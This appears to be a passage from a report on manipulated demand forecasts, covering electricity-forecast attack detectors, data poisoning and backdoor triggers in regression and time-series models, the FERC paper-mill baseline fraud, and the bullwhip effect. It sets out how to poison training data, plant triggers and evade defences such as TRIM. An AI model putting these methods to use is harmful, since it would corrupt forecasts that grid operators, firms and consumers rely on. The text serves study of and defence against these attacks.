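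### Detecting and repairing false readings

Retraining a large pretrained model to resist attacks can take months of computing, according to Liu and colleagues, who recommend filtering the inputs instead. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to electricity forecasting, building a three-stage system that leaves the forecaster unchanged.

A detector screens each window of 256 hourly readings before the operator uses the forecast. Because nobody yet knows the actual demand, it splits the window in two, forecasts the later part from the earlier part and compares the result with the recorded readings. Six small models each score a different type of evidence, such as the time of day, the shape of the forecast or the error in that test. A seventh model combines their scores and accepts or rejects the window. The researchers trained all seven together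 by reinforcement learning, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and slow decisions.

If the detector rejects a window, the system tries to repair it. A wavelet transform separates the readings into a slow-moving trend and four levels of finer detail. The system then shrinks the detail, where sudden false changes would show up, by an amount based on a similar window from the same customer's past. If no past window is similar enough, the system instead uses a persistence forecast, which carries recent demand forward.

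The third stage looks for attacks on the wider power system. Claude Code, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, searches equipment logs for signs of an intrusion and has to cite the log entries behind each warning. A person then decides how to respond.

The best version of the detector, built around Time-LLM, had F1 scores between 0.92 and 1.00 on three electricity datasets and two kinds of attack, one from Liu and colleagues. The version built around TimesFM scored as low as 0.78. Half the test windows were attacked, so a detector that flagged every window as attacked would have scored 0.67. TimeGPT's built-in anomaly detection did worse than that, scoring 0.15 to 0.32.

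In a separate comparison, the best detector caught 96.2 percent of attacks and wrongly rejected 2.2 percent of clean windows. If only one window in 1,000 were under attack, there would be about 23 false alarms for every attack caught, so the repair stage has to avoid damaging genuine data. It made the forecast noticeably worse in 2.1 percent of the windows it repaired. During rare events, that figure was 9.7 percent, and the system found a suitable past window only about half the time.

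Repair brought the forecasts partway back toward the clean ones. It cut the squared distance from the clean forecast by 39 to 89 percent with Time-LLM, but by only 9 to 45 percent with TimesFM. The ordinary distance fell by roughly 22 to 67 percent with Time-LLM and 5 to 26 percent with TimesFM.

The attacks in these tests seem to have been large. Shi and colleagues score an altered history by its squared distance from the true one, scaled so that a flat line at the true average scores 1. The attacked histories scored at least 2.4 on average, and even the repaired ones scored at least 1.58. For a series whose standard deviation is a fifth of its average, a 2 percent change like the one in the language-model study would score about 0.01. Unless a few nearly flat windows inflated the averages, the detector was mostly tested on changes larger than the normal ups and downs in demand.

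Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst. Some control messages must be processed and sent within 16 milliseconds, so the slowest case leaves only 1.5 milliseconds for sending. The log search found 14 of 18 simulated attacks and raised 5 false alarms in 30 days. It caught only two of the four that tampered with measurements to mislead the control centre, the type most like an attempt to distort a forecast.

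### How an informed attacker might respond

Shi and colleagues assume the attacker knows how the defence works, but not its exact settings. However, they tested two existing attacks without adapting either one to get past the defence.

An attacker who did adapt could raise the readings slowly. The repair mainly shrinks the fine detail and preserves the trend, so a gradual increase would probably remain after the repair. The internal test might miss it too, because the earlier and later parts of the window would both be too high by similar amounts. When the detector accepts a window, the system adds it to the recent history it uses for later decisions. The attacker could therefore shift what counts as normal, as in the supermarket experiment, where a gradual change in sales got past the monitor.

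An attacker who knew about the persistence forecast might instead try to get a window rejected. If they sent strange readings just before demand normally falls in the evening, and no similar window existed in the customer's history, the system would carry the afternoon's high demand forward. The operator would then schedule too much power, even though the detector had worked correctly.

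## Poisoned training records in a demand regression

The attacks described so far altered recent figures fed to a trained model, such as the supermarket's last three weeks of sales. Poisoning the training data biases the model itself, so later forecasts can be wrong even when every recent figure is genuine. In 2023, supply-chain researchers studied a poisoning attack on linear regression, which predicts demand as a weighted sum of features such as price, season and discount. The attacker tries to control the forecast for one chosen case while leaving the model's overall performance intact, so a firm that judges its forecaster by average error would not notice the attack.

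### How one false record moves the line

Suppose a shop forecasts a product's weekly sales from the size of that week's discount. It has 100 weekly records and expresses each discount as a score. The scores average zero and their squares add up to 100, so one point is one standard deviation. A score of 0 is an ordinary week and a score of 3 is an unusually deep discount. The shop fits its model by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared misses:

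sales = 100 + 20 × discount score

The forecast for a deep-discount week is therefore 160. Someone adds a false record of 210 sales in a week with a score of 3. Its residual, the gap between the recorded sales and the line, is 50.

A least-squares line always balances its residuals in two ways. The residuals add up to zero, and they still add up to zero after each one is multiplied by its discount score. The false record upsets both balances, so the line has to move. Raising the intercept by 1 lowers the sum of the genuine residuals by 100, and raising the slope by 1 lowers their weighted sum by 100. If e is the false record's residual after the refit, the new balances are

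100 × rise in intercept = e

100 × rise in slope = 3e

The line has also moved toward the false record, so e is smaller than 50:

e = 50 − (rise in intercept + 3 × rise in slope) = 50 − 0.1e

This gives e = 45.5. The intercept rises by 0.45 and the slope by 1.36, so the forecast rises by about 4.5 units for a deep-discount week but by only 0.45 for an ordinary week. At a score of −3, the forecast falls by 3.6.

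For any target score t and false record with score p, the same steps give

forecast shift = residual × m(t, p) / (1 + m(p, p))

where m(t, p) = 1/n + t × p / S, n is the number of genuine records and S is the sum of their squared scores. The term m(t, p) measures how closely the false record's features match the target's. Here it is 0.10 for a deep-discount week and 0.01 for an ordinary one. With many features, m becomes a matrix product, but the formula keeps the same form. Statisticians call m(p, p) the record's leverage.

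An outsider usually can't insert a whole record, but could place 50 fake orders during a real deep-discount week. That week is already in the data, so the shift is 50 × 0.10, or 5 units. Each unit of shift takes ten fake orders, which is much less effective than attacking the shop's two-day rule, where ten false units on the latest day raised the next three forecasts by a total of 18. But the poisoned record affects every later deep-discount forecast until the shop drops it from the training data, and genuine sales dilute it slowly. If the next deep-discount week sells 160 units, the shift from the added record falls only from 4.5 to 4.2.

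Deleting genuine records can also shift a forecast. If a real deep-discount week had sold 30 units fewer than the line predicted, removing it would raise the forecast for such weeks by 30 × 0.10 / 0.90, or 3.3 units. *Unlearning Attacks for Regression Learning*, by Chen, Shi and colleagues, proposes an attack of this kind that uses data-removal requests, which are meant to protect privacy, to influence a regression model's prediction for a chosen target.

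### Why the average error hides the attack

Suppose the shop's forecasts for its genuine weeks typically miss by 20 units, which matches the standard deviation in the newsvendor example. The table shows what happens when the attacker adds several copies of the same false record.

| False records | Share of training data | Shift, deep-discount week | Shift, ordinary week | Typical error on genuine weeks |
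|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.5 | 0.45 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 16.7 | 1.7 | 20.7 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 25.0 | 2.5 | 21.5 |

Ten false records raise the typical error by less than 8 percent, which a manager could easily blame on a bad season. With the newsvendor example's costs, they raise the expected cost of a deep-discount order from 77 to about 126, but add less than 1 to the cost of an ordinary week's order. Each further copy shifts the line less, because the line has already moved toward the false records, and the total shift can never exceed their residual of 50.

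When the false records copy the target's features, the damage to the average follows a simple rule:

added average squared error = shift² / (n × leverage)

A rare target has high leverage, so the attacker can move its forecast far with little effect on the average error. Suppose a different forecaster covers 100 products, with ten records and a separate base level for each. One false record 50 units too high raises its product's forecast by 50/11, again about 4.5 units, and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The average squared error rises by 0.2, compared with 2.1 in the discount example. Features that products share, such as the season, would spread some of the shift to other products.

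A related experiment, *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting* (2019), poisons a linear regression of electricity load. It searches for the best false data with line search and simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse answer to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. It then uses the result to attack other models, including neural networks. The tests used data from a 2012 forecasting competition and included an outlier detector.

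### The first systematic study

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) present what they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. They attacked four versions of linear regression on three datasets: warfarin (a drug that prevents blood clots) doses, loan interest rates, and house prices. False records made up 4 to 20 percent of the training data.

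In the paper's strongest attack, the attacker copies genuine records and moves each outcome to the opposite end of its range. The attacker then repeatedly refits the model, calculates how a small change to each false record would affect the model's error, and changes the records to increase that error. Earlier attacks, designed for models that sort things into categories, changed only the features. Changing the outcomes as well did up to 6.83 times as much damage, measured in squared error, as an adapted version of an earlier attack. The changes move each outcome further from the original line, as the shift formula would suggest.

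In the worst case, the average squared error was 155.7 times that of the clean model. Under LASSO, a version of linear regression that favours models with few features, a poisoning rate of 20 percent changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 139 percent for half of the patients and by at least 359 percent for a tenth. Changes this large must have been increases, unless the model predicted negative doses. At a poisoning rate of 8 percent, the median change was 75 percent.

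Smaller amounts of poisoned data can also increase error. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) reports that 2 percent false records raised the average squared error to 150 percent in a medical application.

To poison an ordinary least squares model, the attacker needs the clean model and the features, but not the individual sales figures. Jagielski and colleagues prove that replacing every genuine outcome with the clean model's prediction leaves the poisoned model unchanged. A simpler attack, which needs even less information, draws random records with roughly the same averages and correlations as the training data, then pushes their features and outcomes to the ends of their ranges. It took a fraction of a second, compared with several minutes for the strongest attack on house prices, and usually did somewhat less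 damage.

The researchers tested only untargeted attacks and left targeted ones to future work. Their results show how strongly false records can distort individual predictions, but not how well an attacker could inflate one product's forecast while keeping the rest accurate. The loan results suggest that poisoning raises the error by a smaller factor when a straight-line model already fits the data badly.

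### Refitting on the records that fit best

Jagielski and colleagues also designed a defence called TRIM. Suppose the shop has 110 records and believes ten are false. TRIM picks 100 at random and fits a line to them. It then selects the 100 records with the smallest residuals from all 110 and fits a new line to those. It repeats this selection and fitting until the error stops falling. A record dropped early can return later if a new line fits it better.

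Under the strongest attack, TRIM kept the average squared error at most 1 percent above the clean model's on all three datasets. Older methods for handling outliers did much worse. On the house data, the attack multiplied the squared error of ridge regression, which keeps the model's weights small, by 60. Huber regression, which gives large misses less weight, made the error another 3.3 times worse. RANSAC, which fits lines to random subsets and looks for one that suits most of the data, reduced the error to 4.7 times the clean level.

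Those tests used records designed to do as much damage as possible. The shop's false records are less extreme. After the refit, a single false record has a residual of about 45. If genuine residuals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, about two of the 100 genuine weeks should have residuals at least that large. A shop that set TRIM to remove one record would therefore probably discard a genuine week and keep the false one.

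With ten false records, TRIM would fail even if its search found the subset with the lowest error. Dropping all ten leaves a total squared error of about 40,000 on the genuine weeks. Keeping them and dropping the ten worst-fitting genuine weeks leaves only about 34,000, so TRIM would keep the false records. The deep-discount forecast would still be about 26 units too high.

TRIM comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't rule out this result. If a is the number of false records for each genuine one, the best possible TRIM solution satisfies

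average squared error on some share (1 − a) of genuine records ≤ (1 + a / (1 − a)) × clean model's average squared error

In the shop, a is 0.1 and the limit is about 444. The 90 genuine weeks that TRIM keeps have an average squared error of roughly 320, well below the limit. The guarantee limits only the average error over most records, so the error on a rare target can still be large.

### Records that look normal

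Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed false records to avoid detection. Their attack maximises

s × damage to the model − (1 − s) × risk of detection

At s = 1, the attack is optimized only for damage. At lower values, it is also optimized to keep the false records close to either of two lines, one standard deviation above and one below the clean model's predictions. Many genuine records are that far from the predictions, so the false records' residuals look ordinary. Each does less harm than an extreme record, but the attacker can add more of them.

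The researchers tested the attack on data about loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliances' energy use. They repeated each test ten times, with false records making up between 0 and 45 percent of the training data. The attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence. One defence, SEVER, rejects records that pull the model strongly in an unusual direction. In most tests at s = 0.1, where avoiding detection matters most, predictions were worse with TRIM, Huber regression or SEVER than with no defence. Small neural networks were generally harder to protect than linear models.

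The test settings put some of these defences at a disadvantage. Because the poisoning rate went up to 45 percent, the researchers set the defences to reject 40 percent of records at every poisoning rate. At a rate of 10 percent, a defence that removed every false record would also discard a third of the genuine ones. A firm with a better estimate of the poisoning rate might get better results. But in a separate simulated example, TRIM was given the correct rate and still began to miss false records when they made up about 24 percent of the data.

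The attack avoids detection only by keeping false records close to the model's predictions, so other checks might catch it. The shop's ten false weeks have ordinary-looking residuals, but a score of 3 is very rare, so ten such weeks among 110 would stand out. The shop could compare them with its calendar of past promotions, though fake orders that raised sales in real promotional weeks would pass that check.

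### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean, that can be used without knowing how many records are false. It fits a Bayesian linear regression and uses the standard deviation of each prediction, which combines the ordinary noise in the data with uncertainty about the fitted line. False records that are inconsistent with the genuine ones increase the estimated noise, so the standard deviation grows as poisoning increases.

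BayesClean accepts records within 0.5 standard deviations of the prediction, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects those further away. In the experiments it rejected the flagged records too. It performed about as well as the other defences at low poisoning rates and better than most of them once false records exceeded 20 to 30 percent of the data. In the simulated example where TRIM began to fail at 24 percent, BayesClean still removed the false records at 30 percent. DUTI also did well on most datasets, but it needs a small set of records the firm knows are genuine.

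The strict cut-off could cost a shop money. If residuals follow a normal distribution, only about 38 percent of genuine records lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction. The study's formula also compares absolute values, so for sales, which are never negative, it would reject only records that are too high. The remaining data would tend to produce forecasts that are too low.

Even a symmetric cut-off wouldn't fully repair the shop's forecast. With ten false records, the estimated standard deviation is about 22, so BayesClean would keep only records within about 11 units of the poisoned line. It would remove all the false records, which lie 25 units above the line, but also roughly 60 of the 100 genuine ones. The remaining records are those closest to the poisoned line, so a line refitted to them would, by a rough calculation, still forecast about 22 units too many for a deep-discount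 week. The experiments measured average error under untargeted attacks, so they would not have revealed this problem.

Another defence examines the training data as a whole. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) offers a test for unusual patterns shared by many records. A data manager can run it before fitting the model. The theory covers linear regression and attacks that add the same signal to many records. According to the paper, attackers could also use this work to make their poison harder to find.

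As a more direct check before approving a large order, a planner could use the shift formula to calculate how much the forecast would change without each training record, then verify the few that change it most. For a deep-discount week, that would mean checking a handful of past promotions against payments or delivery records. Removing one false record may barely change the forecast if similar ones remain, so the planner would also need to test removing similar records together.

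### Planted triggers

Some poisoned models forecast normally until a particular pattern appears in their input. Security researchers call the pattern a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor. The attacker uses false training records to teach the model to respond to the trigger, then introduces it when they want a false forecast.

Suppose the shop's records include a field for a promotion code the shop has never used, so the field is zero in all 100 weeks. One false record has a 1 in that field and sales 50 units above the line. Least squares can fit this record perfectly by giving the code a weight of 50, which doesn't affect the fit to the genuine records because the field is zero in all of them. Forecasts made without the code stay the same, so even a careful test on genuine data would find no increase in error. When someone enters the code, the forecast rises by 50 units.

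Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single false record can also be enough under more general conditions. Their attacker doesn't know the individual training records, only how many there are, how large their features can be, and how the developer trains the model. For linear regression, the attacker can also send inputs to the poisoned model and see its predictions. If genuine records don't vary in the direction of the trigger, as with the unused code, the poisoning doesn't change the linear model's predictions on genuine data. Otherwise the effect is limited and shrinks as the training set grows.

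The worst-case guarantee can require a false record with feature values far larger than those in any genuine record, although much smaller values worked in the researchers' tests. The researchers didn't study whether a defender could detect the false record. A simple check for values outside the normal range might catch the larger values. The shop could also block the unused code by deleting that field from its model.

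Triggers in time-series forecasters are harder to remove because they can be patterns in the sales history itself. In 2024, researchers developed triggers for neural networks that forecast several series together. The attacker adds the pattern to some of the series, and only their forecasts change. The method limits the pattern's size and matches its frequency to that of normal data to make it look less suspicious. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to long-range forecasts and reports that a subtle trigger can steer hundreds of future predictions toward a chosen pattern.

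An attacker could use such a trigger to inflate a forecast just before a shop placed its order for the season. If the trigger consisted only of increases in sales, a short run of fake orders might be enough to activate it. But the attacker would need access first to the training data and later to the recent sales history. An employee or a regular supplier might have both, while an intruder who got in once would have to find another way to activate the trigger.

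## Paper mills that raised their own electricity baselines

Unlike the attackers in the poisoning experiments, two paper mills in Maine inflated estimates of their electricity demand without writing false records, according to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets. In July 2007, each mill changed how it ran its own generator for five days while the regional grid operator was estimating how much electricity the mill normally took. The operator then paid both mills for more than six months because it had overestimated their demand.

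### Paying customers to use less

A grid operator that needs to balance supply and demand can call on more power stations or pay large customers to take less from the grid. The second option is a form of demand response. To work out the payment, the operator needs to know how much the customer would have taken without it. No meter can measure that, so the operator estimates it from past use. This estimate is the customer's baseline, and the payment for each hour is

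payment = price × (baseline − metered load)

A baseline is a simple demand forecast, usually an average of the customer's electricity use on recent days. If it is 1 megawatt too high, the operator pays for 1 megawatt of reduction that nobody made. The payment goes to the customer whose use determines the baseline.

### How New England set baselines

ISO New England, which operates the region's grid, started its Day-Ahead Load Response Program in June 2005. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Lincoln Paper and Tissue, one of the two mills, details the rule.

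ISO New England set a new customer's initial baseline by averaging the customer's draw from the grid for each hour of the day over the first five business days after approval. After that, it recalculated the baseline daily as a weighted average of the previous day's baseline and the new meter readings. It skipped weekends, holidays and any day for which it had accepted the customer's offer to use less.

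Customers made these offers a day ahead, for the hours between 7 am and 6 pm on working days. Each offer stated an amount and a minimum price between $50 and $1,000 per megawatt-hour. ISO New England accepted an offer if the market price reached that minimum, and then paid the market price, so asking for only $50 didn't reduce the payment. A customer that fell short of its offer had to buy back the difference.

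Excluding the accepted days from the baseline protected honest customers. Suppose a factory normally draws 30 megawatts and cuts this to 10 whenever the operator pays it to. If those days counted, its baseline would fall toward 10 and the payments would disappear, even though the factory was still making real cuts.

### The rule with invented loads

The numbers in this example are invented. A factory needs 50 megawatts around the clock. Its own generator supplies 40, and it draws the other 10 from the grid. On the five baseline days, it turns the generator down by 20 megawatts between 7 am and 6 pm, so it draws 30 from the grid. Its baseline is its average draw during those hours, which is 30 megawatts.

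On the sixth working day, the factory runs its generator normally again and draws 10 megawatts. It has offered a reduction of 20 megawatts at the lowest allowed price, and the operator has accepted. At a market price of $80 per megawatt-hour, the factory receives 20 × 11 hours × $80, or $17,600, for operating as usual. If grid power costs $30 per megawatt-hour more than running the generator, the five staged days cost $33,000, which the factory recovers with two days of payments.

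Suppose the daily update sets the baseline to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the new reading. The result then depends on whether the operator accepts the offers.

| Working days after the baseline period | Baseline if every offer succeeds | Baseline if every offer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| 10 | 30.0 | 17.0 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 12.4 |

The effect of false sales on the shop's two-day forecasting rule faded within days, but the factory's inflated baseline lasts as long as the operator keeps accepting its offers. The factory therefore does best by always asking for the minimum price. Over 130 working days, about as long as the two mills took part, it would collect about $2.29 million. If the baseline updated every day, even when an offer was accepted, the payments would shrink by a tenth each day and never total more than $176,000.

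### Rumford Paper

The mill in Rumford, Maine, used about 95 megawatts and usually generated almost all of it with its own 110-megawatt generator. In mid-2007, Richard Silkman, the managing member of the consultancy Competitive Energy Services (CES), proposed that the mill join the programme. According to the facts that Rumford accepted in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the plan was to turn the generator down while ISO New England measured the baseline, then make daily offers at the minimum price.

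The five baseline days fell between 24 and 30 July. The mill's draw from the grid jumped to between 30 and 45 megawatts just before 7 am and dropped to between 5 and 10 just after 6 pm. Rumford expected to spend $120,000 on the extra electricity and earn it back within a week. ISO New England paid $36,193 for the first day of offers, according to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against CES. Rumford kept 85 percent of the revenue, so four such days would have covered the $120,000.

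The offers continued until early February 2008. The market price was almost always above $50, so nearly all the offers succeeded and the baseline hardly moved. Rumford ran the mill and generator as it had before July. New England's electricity consumers paid $3,336,964.63 for reductions that FERC's enforcement staff concluded had never happened. Rumford received $2,836,419.08 of this, about 24 times what the staged days had cost. CES received $166,841.13, and the rest went to Constellation NewEnergy, which had enrolled the mill in the programme.

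### Lincoln Paper and Tissue

Lincoln did the same on a much smaller scale. The mill used about 20 megawatts, most of it from the grid. During its baseline days, it turned down an old generator by 3 megawatts, which raised its draw from the grid from about 16 megawatts to 19. This cost about $10,000. ISO New England later paid $445,901.21 for Lincoln's participation, of which the mill received $379,016.03.

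Lincoln's baseline changed nine times, falling from 19.39 megawatts to 17.73 by February 2008, when it was still well above the mill's usual draw. The mill had missed the deadline for offers on five days, and ISO New England had rejected its offers on two more. FERC considered the changes accidental because Lincoln had twice checked with Constellation that successful offers would freeze the baseline.

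### True readings and staged behaviour

The meters at both mills accurately recorded draws of 40 megawatts or 19, and the mills paid for that electricity. In the earlier example, the honest factory and the one that staged its baseline would leave the same record of 30 megawatts for five days, then 10 on every day with a successful offer. The two factories differ only in what they would have drawn without the programme.

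Checking the data for accuracy therefore can't expose this kind of manipulation. Someone who alters a temperature feed to shift a load forecast could be caught by a comparison with a second weather provider's data, but a second meter at Rumford would have shown the same readings as the first. FERC did find false statements in what ISO New England was told about the mill's flexibility. CES had said that Rumford could cut its load by 20 megawatts, and every daily offer implied that the mill was willing to change how it operated.

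Other records could have raised suspicion. Both mills ran day and night with a fairly steady load, so there was no ordinary reason for their draw to jump at 7 am and drop at 6 pm. Older meter data would have shown that the five days were unusual, but the rule excluded everything before enrolment. Customers also knew exactly which days would count. If the first baseline had averaged the previous 60 business days, five staged days would have raised Rumford's baseline by only about 3 megawatts. Staging all 60 would have cost around $1.4 million, half of what the mill eventually received.

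The inflated baselines may have done harm beyond the payments. Cheryl LaFleur, a FERC commissioner, warned that grid operators might not be able to rely on the reductions they were expecting. Suppose an operator's regional forecast already counts the invented factory at its usual 10 megawatts. If the operator subtracts the 20 megawatts of reduction it has bought, it will plan for 20 megawatts less generation than the region needs.

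### What Lincoln and the consultants argued

Lincoln argued that nobody had told it how to set a baseline for a mill with its own generator, and that no rule defined "normal" operation. It called the generator unreliable because workers had dismantled it for repairs the previous winter, at a cost of more than $300,000. If so, a baseline without the generator would be a fair guide to the mill's future needs. Lincoln also argued that the generator had been reducing the mill's draw from the grid before the mill joined the programme, and that the programme should reward this reduction.

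FERC replied that the mill had relied on the generator before, during and after the baseline period. Lincoln also turned the generator down shortly before 7 am and back up after 6 pm, which is hard to reconcile with its explanation, because worries about reliability might justify measuring the baseline with the generator turned down all day. FERC answered the point about the existing reduction by saying that the programme paid customers for using less than they otherwise would, and Lincoln had changed nothing after the baseline period.

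Lincoln also disputed the amount, arguing that $154,701.92 of the payments were for genuine reductions, made in hours when it drew more than 3 megawatts less than the baseline. FERC attributed these reductions to unplanned variation in the mill's load and refused to deduct that sum.

CES said it had given one piece of advice, which broke no rule. It questioned whether a mill whose electricity purchases and sales changed from hour to hour had a normal baseline. It denied deceiving anyone, arguing that Constellation and ISO New England both had the meter data and that Silkman had explained the method to Constellation at least three times. When Rumford's generator failed in November 2007, ISO New England had even told CES to restore the July baseline.

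FERC's enforcement staff found no credible evidence that CES had told Constellation about the plan. FERC also noted that someone could have the readings without knowing why they were high, and that ISO New England had recommended the July baseline without knowing how the mill had produced it. FERC held that conduct could be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule. In its view, the $120,000 of extra electricity served only to inflate the baseline.

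CES's other main defence was that the programme was at fault, because its fixed minimum price of $50 would freeze baselines regardless of what customers did. The worked example supports part of this, since the freeze made total payments in the invented scheme about 13 times as large. But a frozen baseline earns a customer little if it is accurate. If Rumford's baseline had reflected its usual draw, the difference between baseline and load would have been close to zero on most days.

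The consultants also compared Rumford with nuclear power stations, which receive payments for being available even though they would run anyway. FERC replied that this programme paid for actual reductions in energy use, not for being available.

### How the cases ended

| | Penalty and repayment in 2013 | Final settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Rumford | $10 million and $2,836,419 | $3,036,419 in total |
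| Lincoln | $5 million and $379,016 | Same amounts, as claims in bankruptcy |
| CES and Silkman | Almost $9 million in total | $1,475,000 in total |

Rumford settled in March 2013. It admitted how it had run the mill and made its offers, but neither admitted nor denied that this was fraud. Because the mill and its parent company were in bankruptcy, FERC accepted the full repayment but only $200,000 of the $10 million penalty. CES said in a statement reported by the Portland Press Herald that FERC had "avoided having to prove its case in court".

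FERC penalised Lincoln, CES and Silkman in August 2013. LaFleur agreed that Lincoln had committed fraud but dissented on the size of its penalty, which she would have set at $2.08 million. Under FERC's guidelines, the penalty had been raised once for the amount of money lost and again for the length of the scheme, although the loss was large because the scheme had lasted for months.

All three refused to pay, and FERC took them to court. In April 2016, a federal judge declined to dismiss the cases and held that the defendants had fair notice that the law prohibited their conduct, according to Troutman Energy Report's *U.S. District Court for Massachusetts Denies Motions to Dismiss FERC Penalty Enforcement* (2016). Lincoln, by then in bankruptcy and selling its assets, settled that June without admitting or denying fraud. FERC acknowledged in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement*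 (2016) that the mill was unlikely to be able to pay in full.

The case against CES and Silkman lasted longer. *Federal Court Allows FERC's Case in Silkman to Proceed* (Pantano and Millar, 2019) reports that a court in Maine rejected their argument in January 2019 that FERC had sued too late. They settled in November 2020. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* lists a penalty of $708,159 and a repayment of $166,841 for CES, and a penalty of $600,000 for Silkman. The total is about a sixth of what FERC had sought. Every case ended in a settlement, so no trial tested FERC's account of what the mills and consultants had intended.

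### Changing the rule

ISO New England told market participants in January 2008 that several customers had learned to profit from inflated baselines. Its market monitors referred the matter to FERC, and the ISO raised the minimum offer price from $50 on 8 February to $121 on 11 February. After that, the minimum followed fuel prices.

The higher minimum price did not change the baseline formula, which ISO New England said could take from several months to more than a year to replace. Instead, offers would fail more often, and each failure would let the baseline move toward the customer's real load. In the invented example, ten failed offers would remove about two-thirds of the inflation. Silkman warned Rumford's managers that this would happen, and the mill stopped making offers when the change took effect. Honest customers also lost out, since they could no longer sell reductions on days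 with moderate prices.

The programme expired in May 2012, and FERC approved new rules for demand response in New England. It let the rules for customers with their own generators vary by region. By 2013, it had accepted New York rules that barred payment for reductions made with such generators, and New England rules that allowed payment if the customer took less from the grid overall.

### Later cases

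FERC has since pursued cases over much larger payments for reductions in electricity use. In August 2023, it approved a settlement with Big River Steel over a demand-response programme run by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. According to FERC, the steelmaker agreed to repay $15.9 million and pay a $6 million penalty, and Entergy Arkansas, its sponsoring utility, agreed to repay $5.0 million. Neither company admitted or denied a violation. FERC's summary doesn't mention an inflated baseline, so the case may have involved a different problem.

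In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million, almost all of it to PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. FERC found that they had collected payments for an energy-efficiency project that didn't reduce electricity use. The companies didn't stage a baseline period, as the mills did for five days, but energy-efficiency payments also depend on how much electricity people would have used otherwise, which neither PJM nor ISO New England could measure with a meter.

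## False demand passing up a supply chain: 73 supermarkets and their supplier

The mills' inflated baselines misled one buyer, the grid operator. In a supply chain, false demand can spread further because each company's orders are the next company's demand. When a shop over-orders, the extra orders look like real demand to its warehouse, which usually raises its own orders to the manufacturer by even more.

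Supply-chain researchers call this growth in the variability of orders the bullwhip effect. Procter & Gamble noticed it in the orders for Pampers nappies. Babies used nappies at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied far more than shop sales, and the company's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied more still. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, name four causes:

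- Forecast updating: a company treats each new order as news about future demand, and adjusts both its forecast and its safety stock.
- Order batching: a company saves up its orders to fill a truck or suit a monthly planning cycle, so its supplier sees a spike and then nothing.
- Price changes: customers stock up during a promotion and then stop buying.
- Rationing: customers exaggerate their orders when they expect a shortage.

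They think sensible decisions are enough to produce all four. Behaviour can add more. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that when language models place the orders in the beer game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain from retailer to factory, their decisions vary even if demand and stock are identical.

In *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (2012), Bray and Mendelson studied 4,689 public US companies between 1974 and 2008. For about two thirds of them, purchases from suppliers varied more than sales to customers, which is known as the bullwhip effect. The average effect was a third smaller after 1994 than before.

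### How 100 false sales become an order for 180

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, derive the amplification for a simple ordering rule. A shop forecasts daily demand as the average of the last p days. It wants enough stock, on the shelf and on order, to cover L days of forecast demand:

target = L × average demand over the last p days

Each day, the shop replaces what it sold yesterday and adds any increase in the target:

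order = yesterday's demand + change in target

As yesterday's demand enters the average, the oldest day drops out. The average therefore changes by the difference between those two days divided by p, and the target changes by L times as much. This gives

order = (1 + L/p) × yesterday's demand − (L/p) × the demand that has just left the average

If L is 4 and p is 5, the two multipliers are 1.8 and 0.8. If someone adds 100 false sales to yesterday's record, the order rises by 180 units, of which 100 replace goods that never left the shelf and 80 come from the higher target. If the warehouse treats those 180 units as extra demand and uses the same rule, it raises its own order by 1.8 × 180, or 324 units. A manufacturer that planned production in the same way would add 583 units.

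Genuine demand sets off the same process. When each day's demand is independent of the last, the variance of the shop's orders is

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

times the variance of its sales. In this example the ratio is 3.88, so the standard deviation of orders is almost twice that of sales. The formula implies that longer delivery times always make the effect worse, but *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that this isn't true for every pattern of demand.

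### What remains after the correction

Five days after the first inflated order, the false sales drop out of the average and the target falls back. The lasting effect depends on whether the false sales also reached the shop's stock records. The table shows how much each order differs from normal.

| | First order | Five days later | Ten days later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock record also false: shop | +180 | −80 | 0 | +100 |
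| Stock record also false: warehouse | +324 | −288 | +64 | +100 |
| Only forecast input false: shop | +80 | −80 | 0 | 0 |
| Only forecast input false: warehouse | +144 | −208 | +64 | 0 |

If the system also deducts the false sales from recorded stock, the shop holds about 100 unneeded units until someone counts the shelves. If someone alters only the sales history used for forecasting, orders rise and then fall by the same amount.

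These totals assume that orders can fall as far as the rule requires. If the shop normally sells 100 units a day, it can cut an order by 80. But in the last row, the warehouse would have to order nothing and return 108 units. If it can't return them, it orders nothing for two days while sales use up the surplus. For a product that sells only 20 units a day, the shop's surplus of 80 would take four days to clear. If the product spoils or goes out of season first, the leftover units become a loss.

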